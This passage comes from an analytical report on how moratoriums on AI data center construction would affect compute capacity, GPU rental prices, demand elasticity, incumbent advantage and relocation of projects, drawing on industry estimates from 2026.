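SemiAnalysis disputes even the narrower claim. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. Their forecast for the end of 2026 changed over six months by about 1% for sites that the largest companies build themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for sites that other developers build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast and has an interest in criticizing its rivals, but satellite images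 are better evidence of construction than press releases.

Delays are common. Sightline found that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 ran late. A data center in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius was supposed to have its first 50 megawatts ready in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that it took 10 or 11 months, which the firm still considers fast.

Of the 21.5 gigawatts announced for 2027, only about 6.3 were under construction in April 2026, according to a secondhand account in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). But a site due in December 2027 could start construction months later and still open on time.

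Estimates of how much capacity will eventually open are also lower than the announced totals. Goldman Sachs predicted that only 50–60% of planned capacity would come online, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026), which describes local opposition and shortages of skilled labor and equipment. Data Center Watch, which tracks that opposition, found that at least 120 US projects were blocked or postponed in the first half of 2026, according to BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*. That count doesn't show how much capacity has been permanently lost, because it combines blocked projects with postponed ones.

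SemiAnalysis thought local moratoriums were likely to delay 2.3 gigawatts of data center capacity. If developers filled that capacity with GB200s, it could hold the equivalent of 2 to 2.8 million H100s, depending on whether the 2.3 gigawatts include cooling. For comparison, Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in those chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

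The freezes in Maine and Indiana would remove little computing capacity, mostly because of where they were proposed or passed. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide freeze, had less than 5 megawatts of data center capacity planned. Four Indiana counties that passed moratoriums had no data centers and only early-stage proposals. The Texas pause could remove far more.

### If chips are the tighter limit

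A blocked building removes compute only if somebody would have filled it. New compute can't exceed either what the new buildings can power or what chip makers can deliver:

$$\text{new compute} = \min(\text{compute the new halls can power},\ \text{compute in the chips delivered})$$

Suppose new data centers with 15 gigawatts of power are due to open in a given year, but chip makers can deliver only enough chips for 12. Without a freeze, 3 gigawatts of data centers would stand empty. If a freeze blocks 5 gigawatts, working capacity falls from 12 gigawatts to 10, a loss of 2 rather than 5.

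The CNAS report argues that chips became the tightest limit on computing capacity in 2026, after two years when the limit was most often power. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and its chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what it could produce. Memory is also scarce. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so manufacturers can't increase supply quickly.

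A chip shortage would reduce the effect of a freeze, but it does not affect every company equally. Microsoft still called energy its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said early in 2026 that their limit had shifted from power to chips. A freeze on buildings would do more harm to a company that has chips on order but nowhere to put them than to one that is short of chips.

The chip shortage in 2026 is also weak evidence about the effect of a permit freeze, which would be felt around 2029. TSMC's chief executive said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027. The head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030. If chip supply caught up by 2029, a lack of data centers would again limit computing capacity just as the freeze began to reduce construction.

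A long freeze could also reduce chip production. CNAS points out that companies order fewer chips when they expect to run short of power, which gives manufacturers less reason to expand. Because factories take years to build, some of the shortfall would remain after the freeze ended. Any stockpile of chips already made would mainly affect model development after the freeze.

### Turbines and grid connections

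Waiting for power can delay a project longer than a moratorium does. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that grid connections take more than five years in some regions, and that developers who want to generate their own power wait four to seven years for new gas turbines. SemiAnalysis puts grid waits at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

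A one-year freeze on the buildings in 2027 might not delay the opening of Oracle's Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico at all, provided that work on its gas pipeline could continue. Oracle planned to run the campus on its own gas turbines, then switched to fuel cells in April 2026 after state regulators questioned the emissions figures. The fuel cells still need a new pipeline, which the state refused to let cross public land, and federal regulators have opened a full review of the route. Oracle had told investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029.

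Companies can often pay to get around a shortage of power. Newkirk and colleagues modeled several ways of powering a data center across the continental United States, and counted the value of the compute a company loses while it waits for power as a cost. On that basis, an off-grid system of solar panels and batteries was the cheapest option in 85% of locations, because it was quick to build. The share fell to 55% if gas equipment arrived faster. When lost compute wasn't counted, solar panels and batteries were rarely the cheapest source of electricity.

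A company can use money to get around a legal freeze only by building somewhere else. So a freeze probably removes the most computing capacity where developers are rich enough to overcome every other obstacle. The largest AI companies fit that description better than the newcomers who made many of the speculative announcements.

A local freeze may also let data centers elsewhere open sooner, even if the blocked projects don't relocate. Several major makers of electrical equipment have orders for the next three or four years. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that when a buyer drops out of the queue, the next one takes the slot. A national freeze would leave no American project to take the slot.

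### The American share of the world's compute

A national freeze would matter worldwide because most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (October 2026) estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone there and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, so it reflects where the chips went and not who owns them.

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If the US share of that capacity was also 72%, the country had about 11 million H100-equivalents.

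In a worldwide version of the two-year example, compute starts at 100, with 72 in the United States. Without a freeze, both the United States and the rest of the world grow 4.41-fold, bringing the total to 441. If the United States allows no new power but lets operators replace chips, its compute reaches only 141, while the rest of the world reaches 123. The total is then about 265, or 40% less than without the freeze. If the United States also forbids chip replacement, the total is about 195, or 56% less.

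Those losses would be smaller if companies built the blocked capacity abroad, or if the chips meant for American buildings went to other countries, where they could fill data halls that would otherwise stand empty.

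## What a shortage does to the price of compute

If a freeze left the world with 30% less compute than it would otherwise have had, renting compute would probably cost 20% to 100% more. The range is wide because nobody has a good estimate of how much customers cut back when the price rises. Other prices could fall at the same time, including the price of data center chips.

### Chips, GPU-hours, computation and tokens

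"The price of compute" can mean four things. The price of a chip is what a buyer pays to own it. An Nvidia B200, from the same generation as the GB200, cost about $40,000 in late 2025, according to *The Architecture of the Future*, from the investor newsletter Temple 8. The price of a GPU-hour is what a customer pays to use a chip that somebody else has installed and powered. The price of a unit of computation is the GPU-hour price divided by the work the chip does in an hour. The price of a token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word, is what people pay to use a finished model. Companies usually quote it per million tokens.

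The price per hour and the price per computation can move in different directions. If an H100 rents for $2.35 an hour and a GB200 for $4.70, a customer who switches to the GB200 pays twice as much per hour but 21% less for the same computation, because the GB200 does 2.53 times as much work per hour.

The cost of producing tokens can diverge from chip rents even more. According to Temple 8's figures, an H100 produces about 3,000 tokens a second, while a B200 using a less precise number format produces about 12,300. If both chips are always busy, a million tokens cost $0.25 on an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour and $0.20 on a B200 rented for $8.92 an hour. Idle time can matter more than the choice of chip. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites a study in which a million output tokens cost from $0.21 to $15.25 on identical H100s,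 depending on how busy they were.

Token prices are a poor guide to how scarce compute is, because they fell in 2026 while compute rents rose. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of its Opus 5, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz in *There's not enough AI*. Within a week, OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%.

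A freeze on new data centers would probably raise rents and could lower chip prices. If Nvidia kept delivering chips and customers had nowhere to plug them in, some buyers would cancel orders or resell. Chip prices would fall less if operators could replace old chips with the new ones or send the new ones abroad. China has had the opposite problem, because US export rules limit its supply of chips. Restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled in price on the Chinese black market in the first half of 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*.

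### What a powered hall is worth

When nobody can build more data centers, owners of existing ones can charge more than their costs require. Economists call this extra income scarcity rent. A cost formula from Matsuoka, a computer scientist at Japan's RIKEN research institute, gives a sense of how large it could be:

$$\text{hourly cost} = \frac{P k}{8760\,T} + \frac{W}{1000} \times \text{PUE} \times c_e + o$$

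Here $P$ is the price of the chip, and $k$ is a multiplier of 1.5 to cover the rest of the system. $T$ is the four years over which the owner writes off the hardware, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. $W$ is the chip's power in watts, PUE (1.3 here) is the ratio of total facility power to IT power, and $c_e$ is the electricity price, 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. $o$ is 25 cents for operations.

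A $40,000 B200 that draws 1,000 watts costs $1.71 an hour for the hardware and 10 cents for electricity. Operations bring the total to about $2.07. That total excludes the building and interest. At $14 billion per gigawatt, the building costs $28,000 for a chip that needs 2,000 watts including its share of other equipment, or about 21 cents an hour over 15 years.

In this example, the input that a moratorium restricts is only about a tenth of the hourly cost, but the chip earns nothing without it. One estimate put the market price of renting a B200 at $6.62 an hour in December 2026. At that price, more than $4 an hour is left for interest, idle time and profit. In 2026 much of that margin reflected a shortage of chips. In a freeze, halls might be scarce instead of chips, and hall owners could then demand more of the margin as rent.

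A ban on replacing chips would change which owners gain from a shortage. When power is limited but replacement is allowed, old chips take up space that newer ones could use better. Matsuoka estimates that Nvidia's Rubin chips move about 2.2 times as much data per watt as H100s, and that replacing H100s pays off once the market price of moving data is slightly above Rubin's full cost. If a freeze banned replacement, newer chips could not displace old ones in existing halls, and the rents earned by owners of old chips could rise too.

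### How much a shortfall raises the price

The size of the price increase depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which customers reduce their use when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, demand is

$$Q = A p^{-\varepsilon}$$

where $Q$ is the quantity of compute, $p$ is its price, $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity, and $A$ stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of customers. Suppose a freeze reduces supply to a fraction $q$ of what it would have been. The price has to rise until customers want only that much:

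$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} = q^{-1/\varepsilon}$$

This assumes that supply cannot respond. In practice operators might keep old chips running longer, sell time that used to go idle, or finish exempt projects sooner. If supply grows by $\sigma$ percent for each 1% rise in price, the formula becomes

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} = q^{-1/(\varepsilon+\sigma)}$$

The table shows the effect of a 30% shortfall, so $q$ is 0.7. The last two columns assume a supply elasticity of 0.5, chosen only for illustration.

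| Demand elasticity | Price, fixed supply | Total spending, fixed supply | Price, responsive supply | Compute still missing, responsive supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.04× | 1.43× | 1.43× | 16% |
| 1 | 1.43× | 1.00× | 1.27× | 21% |
| 2 | 1.20× | 0.84× | 1.15× | 25% |

When the price elasticity of demand is below 1, customers as a group spend more on less compute, and when it is above 1, they spend less in total. Owners of existing data centers gain either way, because they sell the same amount as before at a higher price. Customers lose, as do the companies that wanted to build new data centers.

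If supply were otherwise fixed, a two-year American freeze that removed 40% of the world's compute would multiply the price by 2.78, 1.67 or 1.29 at these three elasticities. Current local moratoriums would raise prices far less. The 2.3 gigawatts they are likely to delay could hold at most about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, while the world might have around 39 million by early 2027 if capacity keeps growing at its recent rate. Even if all the delayed capacity had been due by then, prices would rise by less than 8% at an elasticity of 1.

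All of these figures compare rents under a freeze with what they would have been without one, so they don't mean that rents would rise from today's level. If rents would otherwise have fallen by 30%, a freeze that multiplied them by 1.43 would leave them where they started, and the effect wouldn't be visible from the rental price alone.

### Weak estimates of elasticity

The evidence on elasticity is poor. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that demand for running AI models has an elasticity above 1, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile, but it does not measure this. An elasticity above 1 would fit the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century argument that more efficient use of coal would increase total coal consumption.

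Most of the available data are on tokens. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026, its paid token use grew 44-fold and spending grew 7.6-fold, while the average price fell 83% (EconoTimes, *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell*, 2026). If the lower price caused all the growth, the elasticity was about 2.2. But AI agents were spreading quickly that year, so use would surely have grown even at constant prices. If it would have grown tenfold anyway, the elasticity was about 0.8.

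EconoTimes also reports that OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity was 5.5 for April to June but only 1.2 for October to mid-November. Customers' sensitivity to price probably didn't change that much in a few months, so the measure likely also reflected new models and customers.

Figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, have the same problem. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that token use among Ramp's customers grew 11.1-fold while spending grew 4.7-fold. Attributing all of the growth in token use to falling prices would give an elasticity of 2.8.

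A temporary discount is a better test of how demand responds to price, because the price changes suddenly for a known reason. During one such discount, OpenAI's Terra and Luna models went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, an OpenRouter analysis, found that about three-quarters of that gain in share came at the expense of other developers. When customers switch models, demand for the discounted model looks very elastic, even if total demand barely changes. The three-quarters figure is only rough evidence of switching, though, because shares always add up to 100% and total use was growing.

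*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) studied more carefully the narrower question of whether developers use more tokens per request when their supplier charges less. The estimates ranged from −0.12 to +0.19 depending on the statistical method, so even the direction of the effect was unclear. Tokens per request among coding agents rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October as prices fell, but agents also became able to handle harder tasks.

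The elasticity of demand for GPU-hours depends on compute's share of the token price as well as on the elasticity of demand for tokens. Suppose compute makes up 60% of the price of a token and the elasticity of token demand is 1.2. A 10% rise in GPU rents then raises the token price by 6%, which reduces token use by about 7%. The elasticity of demand for GPU-hours is about 0.7, or higher if companies also find ways to produce each token with less compute.

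There seem to be no usable estimates of the price elasticity of demand for training and experiment compute. A laboratory that spends a fixed dollar amount on research compute has an elasticity of 1, since doubling the price halves what it can buy. A laboratory that can raise more money when prices rise has a lower elasticity.

For a shortage lasting a year or two, an elasticity between 0.5 and 1 seems more plausible than 2. The high estimates from token data include ordinary growth and switching between models as well as the effect of price. In that range, a 30% shortfall would raise the price by about 40% to 100% before supply responded. Customers have more ways to adjust over a longer period, so the price increase should shrink.

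### The shortage of 2026

Compute became scarce in 2026, but moratoriums did not cause the shortage. The first sharp price rise came before any state had a moratorium, and local moratoriums had delayed almost no capacity. The shortage is still useful evidence of how the market behaves when demand for compute exceeds supply.

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. These prices are the midpoints of the ranges between the 25th and 75th percentiles ($1.45–1.95 and $2.00–2.70) in the firm's monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers of compute. SemiAnalysis checks the survey against actual transactions, including some it arranges itself. These transactions give it good access to private prices, but it also sells the data and has a business interest in the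 rental market.

Demand came mostly from AI agents that work through many steps, especially coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about three months. Open models, image and video generation, and AI labs that had recently raised money added to demand.

A jump in memory prices also hurt supply. Contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach about four and five times their year-earlier levels. Server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in component costs, and some operators delayed or abandoned installations. By the time of the report, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

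The posted price of short-term compute hardly moved at first. SemiAnalysis's composite index for the H100, which gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies, was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. But on-demand H100s, which customers rent without a long commitment, had been sold out since February. Providers usually keep on-demand prices fixed for long periods, so a shortage first appears as a lack of available chips, which price indexes do not record.

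The 38% rise also isn't enough to calculate the elasticity, because nobody knows how large the shortfall was. With fixed supply, a 15% shortfall would produce that rise at an elasticity of 0.5, a 28% shortfall at 1, and a 48% shortfall at 2. SemiAnalysis calls demand "relatively inelastic (for now)", arguing that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost. If companies earn that much from each dollar of compute, rents could rise a long way before most of them cut back.

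Rental prices for newer chips rose faster. Tunguz reported that the index firm Ornn put the rate for a B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 about six weeks later. By early December it was $8.92, up from $6.38 three months before, according to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Ornn calculated that renting out a B200 at such rates could recover its purchase price in about nine months.

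The level of prices is less certain than their direction. In December, the B200's hourly rental price was $6.62 according to SemiAnalysis and $8.24 according to a new S&P index. Most of the data come from "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. The biggest cloud companies do more of their business under long private contracts. For the H100, transactions averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

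Prices rose most for newer chips. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median listed price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For chips from 2020 to 2023 it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older ones it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The comparison is rough because the mix of providers and chips changed. Rents for some chips were also still below their earlier peak. A one-year H100 contract had cost $2.70–3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023.

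### Delay costs more than electricity

Electricity is a small part of the price of compute. In the model by Newkirk and colleagues, an H100 and its share of the server draw about 0.9 kilowatts on average. Adding 20% for cooling and other overheads brings this to 1.1 kilowatts. That much power costs 6 cents an hour in Houston, where electricity is 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 20 cents an hour in southeastern California, where it is 18.5 cents. The team valued H100 time at $2.40 an hour, so electricity is 2.5% of that value in Houston and 8% in southeastern California.

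A special tariff that doubled a data center's electricity price would therefore raise the cost of a GPU-hour by only a few percent in most places. A moratorium that keeps the data center from opening can cost the company much more. Newkirk and colleagues value each month of delay at the rent the idle chips could have earned. By this measure, at $2.40 per GPU-hour, a year's delay to a site with 100,000 H100s costs $2.1 billion, about 40 times the roughly $53 million the site would spend on electricity in a year at Houston prices.

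That method overstates the loss if the company has not bought the chips yet, because it can postpone the purchase and may get better chips for the same money later. If its costs would have been $1.60 an hour, a year's delay would lose it the other 80 cents of the $2.40 rent, or about $700 million in all. But $2.40 was the rent in a market without a freeze. If a freeze raised the rent to $3.43, as in the example with an elasticity of 1, a year's use of the idle chips would be worth $3 billion.

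Either way, the result explains why companies will pay a lot to build data centers quickly. In the median location, an off-grid solar and battery system was worth its extra cost if an hour of GPU time was worth at least $1.61. A freeze that raised GPU rental prices would make companies willing to pay even more to build in places it did not cover.

### Who pays first

How much a company pays during a shortage depends largely on when it signed its contracts. SemiAnalysis divides the rental market into three parts:

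- Short-term rentals last less than three months and include on-demand access.
- Mid-term contracts last from three months to about three years. Startups and smaller AI laboratories buy much of their compute this way.
- Long-term deals last four or five years. Large AI laboratories dominate them and often take 50 or 100 megawatts at once, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

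Suppose rents double from $2 to $4 an hour. A laboratory that has four-fifths of its compute under old contracts at $2 and rents the rest at $4 pays an average of $2.40, or 20% more than before. A startup that has to rent all its compute at $4 pays 100% more.

Long contracts also affect who collects the scarcity rent. A cloud company that has promised chips at $2 an hour until 2030 cannot charge $4 for them in 2028. The customer could instead profit by subletting the chips, which SemiAnalysis heard some were doing in early 2026. Cloud companies with short contracts gained sooner because they could raise prices as each contract ended.

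Providers used the shortage to change other terms too. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz. Some customers were anxious to secure future supply and paid more than the current on-demand price for long contracts, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April. Nebius, another neocloud, announced that its on-demand rates would rise by 17–21% from October 1, according to Scott (2026).

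A three-year commitment with a large advance payment is hard for a startup that may not last that long. A large laboratory can sign one, and can also renew the contracts for its existing clusters before anyone else can bid for them. SemiAnalysis found laboratories renewing contracts for H100s and H200s, which kept those chips out of the shorter-term market.

The timing of a freeze also affects which buyers face higher rents. If permits stopped in 2027 and supply fell short in 2029, many five-year contracts signed in 2026 would still be running, but those signed in 2024 would be ending just as rents rose. Fast-growing laboratories would also need new contracts every year.

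### Would a freeze protect the largest companies?

Critics of moratoriums warn that a freeze would entrench large companies, which have the advantage of their contracts and can also borrow at lower interest rates. According to SemiAnalysis, newcomers have difficulty getting loans because lenders to neoclouds generally want either a customer with a strong credit rating or a guarantee from one of the largest cloud companies. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two companies with the same chips and customers, one borrowing at 7% and the other at 15%. For every $1 billion borrowed, the second company pays $80 million more in interest a year.

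Established companies also own hardware they have paid for. Matsuoka estimates that a new entrant buying GB300s in 2026 pays 3.2 times as much to move a given amount of data through memory as an incumbent running paid-off H100s. The estimated ratio falls to about 1.9 in 2027, then rises again to three or more. The calculation doesn't include a moratorium, which would make entry even harder by leaving newcomers with nowhere to put new chips.

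The 3.2 figure exaggerates the incumbents' advantage in one respect. It compares the entrant's full cost with an incumbent's cost of keeping old chips running, but leaves out the rent the incumbent could have earned by leasing those chips to someone else. When rents are high, using old chips is expensive even for their owner. The owner is still richer than the entrant and can survive a price war more easily.

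The main reply to the entrenchment argument is that large laboratories also need the most new capacity. A laboratory that wants to triple its compute in a year has to buy two-thirds of the new total at the current price. If rents double from $2 to $4 per chip-hour, its average cost rises 67% to $3.33, so its old contracts protect it much less than they would if it weren't growing. Even the largest laboratories ran short in 2026. Tunguz reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was dropping projects because "we don't have enough compute." Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.25 billion a month for all of xAI's Colossus 1 site, according to Matsuoka. The site has a little over 200,000 chips, so the price is about $8.50 per chip-hour.

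A freeze would probably leave large laboratories with less compute than they had planned but still help them against new rivals. If nobody could add much compute, a laboratory with ten times as much as its challenger would keep most of that lead, though it could not extend it. The challenger would lose the chance to catch up by raising money for more compute.

Companies that own powered data centers would benefit most clearly from a shortage, and these are not always the leading AI developers. Google owns many of its data centers, while OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly tenants and would face higher rents as their contracts ended. Startups that only build products on other companies' models don't need to rent GPUs, so a shortage would affect them through token prices, which depend on both rents and competition between model providers.

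*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) uses a mathematical model in which one company provides an AI model, and two competing firms pay to adapt it with their own data and sell products based on it. As compute gets cheaper, the provider's profits rise and consumers are better off, but the two firms' profits may fall. This suggests that a freeze, by raising the price of compute, would hurt consumers and the provider, while some firms that build on the provider's model might gain.

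The model has only one provider, so it cannot show whether a freeze would entrench OpenAI against a new laboratory. In the model, subsidies for compute help consumers only when compute or data preparation is cheap, while measures that increase price competition between the two firms help only when those costs are high. During a freeze, a government might therefore protect consumers better by encouraging price competition than by subsidizing compute. When supply is fixed, subsidies also push the price up further, because they give some customers more money to bid for the same chips.

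### If demand falls

A freeze would raise prices much less if the AI boom faded before the blocked data centers were due to open. The boom showed signs of fading in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply". Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some startups were quietly trying to rent out capacity they had committed to.

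*AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, cut the rent it charges for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 an hour to about $11 as Anthropic returned chips. New US limits on Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips freed up more capacity. The head of one neocloud estimated the total freed capacity at perhaps 1 gigawatt and thought this was too little to cause a severe glut.

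Customers were also getting more for their money. OpenRouter's paid token use rose 39% in the latest four-week comparison, but spending did not grow. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the most. Dubach (2026) notes in *Jevons Paradox in AI* that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but prices have fallen almost as fast, so greater use does not by itself bring in the revenue to pay for data centers.

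Sizov reports that rental prices dipped once after the new limits and otherwise held fairly steady, and the main B200 indexes were higher in December than three months before. SpaceX's reduced price was still above those indexes, so the cut came at the most expensive end of the market and is compatible with a continuing shortage elsewhere. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner expects rents to reach hundreds of dollars an hour as AI speeds up its own development, though his fund has a large stake in Anthropic and would benefit from strong demand.

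If demand did fall, rents would fall less under a freeze. Suppose customers wanted 40% less compute at every price and the elasticity was 1. With fixed supply, rents would fall by 40%. If a freeze had meanwhile reduced supply by 30%, they would fall by only 14%. The freeze would protect data center owners and their lenders from some of the losses of overbuilding, because customers would pay higher rents than they would without it.

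The risk of overbuilding may be greatest just when a permit freeze would begin to reduce supply. Matsuoka calculates that demand for tokens must roughly double every year for four years for the capacity now planned to pay for itself. The required annual growth ranges from 1.6-fold to 2.4-fold, depending on how quickly models become cheaper to run. He gives a crash a 25% chance and considers capacity due in 2028 and 2029 the most exposed to one. A freeze on permits in 2027 would first affect data centers due around 2029, so some of the projects it stopped might have lost money.

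## Whether construction would move elsewhere

If a county moratorium blocks data center construction, developers can probably build most of that capacity elsewhere in the United States. A national freeze would be much harder to escape, because few countries can build quickly and the federal bill would also ban exports of the chips that AI data centers abroad would need.

If $r$ is the relocation rate, the share of blocked capacity that companies build elsewhere, the net loss is

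$$\text{net loss} = \text{blocked capacity} \times (1 - r)$$

In the earlier example of a two-year American freeze on new power, no construction moved abroad, and the world ended up with 40% less compute than it would have had without the freeze. With fixed supply and a demand elasticity of 1, that shortfall would raise the price of compute by 67%. If a quarter of the blocked compute were built abroad, the shortfall would be 30% and the price would rise by 43%. If half were built abroad, the shortfall would be 20% and the price would rise by 25%. But the rest of the world would then have to end the two years with far more compute than it would have had otherwise: 36% more to absorb a quarter of the blocked compute, and 71% more to absorb half.

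A new data center outside the area under the moratorium counts toward the relocation rate only if nobody would have built it without the moratorium. If every blocked project moves but opens a year late, the relocation rate eventually reaches 100%, although all the blocked capacity is missing for that year.

### What can move, and how far

A smaller share of blocked projects should relocate as a moratorium covers a larger area. A developer who can't build in one county can often build in the next and use the same gas pipeline, contractors and utility. Leaving a state usually means finding a new power supply, and leaving the country also means dealing with foreign permits, data laws and export rules.

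Developers in the United States already avoid political and bureaucratic obstacles by building in friendly states. *The Compute Coalition* (2026), by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, argues that this is why the country builds quickly. As restrictions spread, developers have fewer places to choose from. In November 2026, even Loudoun County, Virginia, often called the data center capital of the country, paused approvals for 12 months (Cornfield, *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, 2026).

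Training can move farthest because no customer is waiting for each step. Data centers across an ocean can also serve most chatbot use, since a signal takes little more than 110 milliseconds to travel through optical fiber from New York to Abu Dhabi and back. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect such delays to matter more for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. Some ordinary cloud services are even harder to move, because they keep copies of a database in separate buildings and the copies must stay synchronized within a millisecond or two. A round trip over 100 kilometers of fiber takes about one millisecond.

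Legal and security concerns also keep some computing in its home country. Many countries require companies to process certain data at home, and governments are reluctant to run military systems abroad. A freeze could therefore push training overseas and leave existing American data centers to customers who can't move.

### Moves within the United States

Nobody seems to have measured a relocation rate for American data centers. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) has the best available dataset, matching 603 local restrictions to 2,191 projects. Of the 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, 16% had started construction by October 2026, compared with 47% of the other projects. But most of the 110 were announced in 2026 and had little time to start. After adjusting for announcement date and size, Miklian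 estimated a gap of about 8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval included zero.

Even that gap would not show how much capacity was lost, because it takes longer to tell whether developers have abandoned a project or moved it. Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects, but ten of those cancellations came before the restriction, so restrictions did not cause all of them. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), which counts blocked or delayed projects, also gives no figure for how many of them moved elsewhere.

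Developers have responded in several ways. In Kentucky in 2025, a developer facing opposition proposed another site in the same state House district (Louisville Public Media, 2025). Walter-Warner (2025) reported that the developer Tract scrapped a 700-acre plan in Chesterfield County, Virginia, but intended to refile it, and that Amazon abandoned a 1,370-acre proposal in Louisa County. Given the size of its construction program, Amazon may well have spent the money elsewhere, but nothing links the Louisa proposal to a particular replacement.

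Google sought different rules for a planned Iowa data center without moving the site. After Linn County spent seven months writing an ordinance on water use and other matters, Google dropped its plan to build under county jurisdiction and turned to the small city of Palo, about two miles away. Palo would annex the land for the campus, according to Inside Climate News' *Google’s Response to an Iowa County’s New Data Center Requirements?* Corridor Business Journal's *Google to shift data center plans from rural Linn County to Palo* quotes county supervisors who thought the company wanted weaker rules. Google told the county that the new path "best prioritizes our long-term investment and the region’s economic benefits," according to the same journal's *Palo approves final reading of data center ordinance* (2026).

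Google had a strong reason to stay, since it is helping to restart the nuclear plant next to the site. By July, Palo had passed its own ordinance and Linn County had begun an 18-month moratorium. Iowa Public Radio's *Linn County considers exception for Google* (2026) reported that the county was considering an exception for data centers attached to nuclear plants, and that Palo's mayor was still waiting for an annexation request. If the county grants the exception or Palo annexes the site, the moratorium will not remove the project's capacity.

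The AI Now Institute's example of an xAI project moving from Memphis to Mississippi is weakly supported. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites an Associated Press story, carried by Newsday, about a $20 billion data center in Southaven, Mississippi. The story describes it as the company's third data center in the Memphis area and doesn't mention a move. Musk also called it the third in the announcement from the Mississippi Governor's Office (2026).

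xAI kept running its Memphis sites, and in late July Musk announced another one there with as many GPUs as the Southaven site, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. What does seem to have crossed the border is some of the power generation. A lawyer for an environmental group told the magazine that dozens of temporary gas turbines disappeared from Memphis around the time similar machines began appearing in Southaven. The case supports AI Now's concern that pollution can move next door, but it is not evidence that a refusal in Memphis moved a data center.

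### Waiting or building abroad

If a national freeze blocks a company's project, the company has to compare building abroad with waiting. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long projects typically take from approval to running chips, excluding the time spent finding and planning a site. The next table applies their estimates to a project that would have received approval in January 2027, assuming the freeze delays American approval by one year.

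| Location | Months from approval to running chips | Opening date |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 22 | November 2028 |
| United States, no freeze | 24 | January 2029 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | November 2029 |
| United States, one-year freeze | 12 + 24 | January 2030 |
| South Korea | 40 | May 2030 |
| Germany | 42 | July 2030 |

Moving to the UAE would save 14 months, but a company would do better to wait than to start in Germany or South Korea. Moving to Britain would save two months, but only if the company didn't still have to find land. Companies should therefore be less likely to relocate during a short freeze with a fixed end date than during a long or open-ended one.

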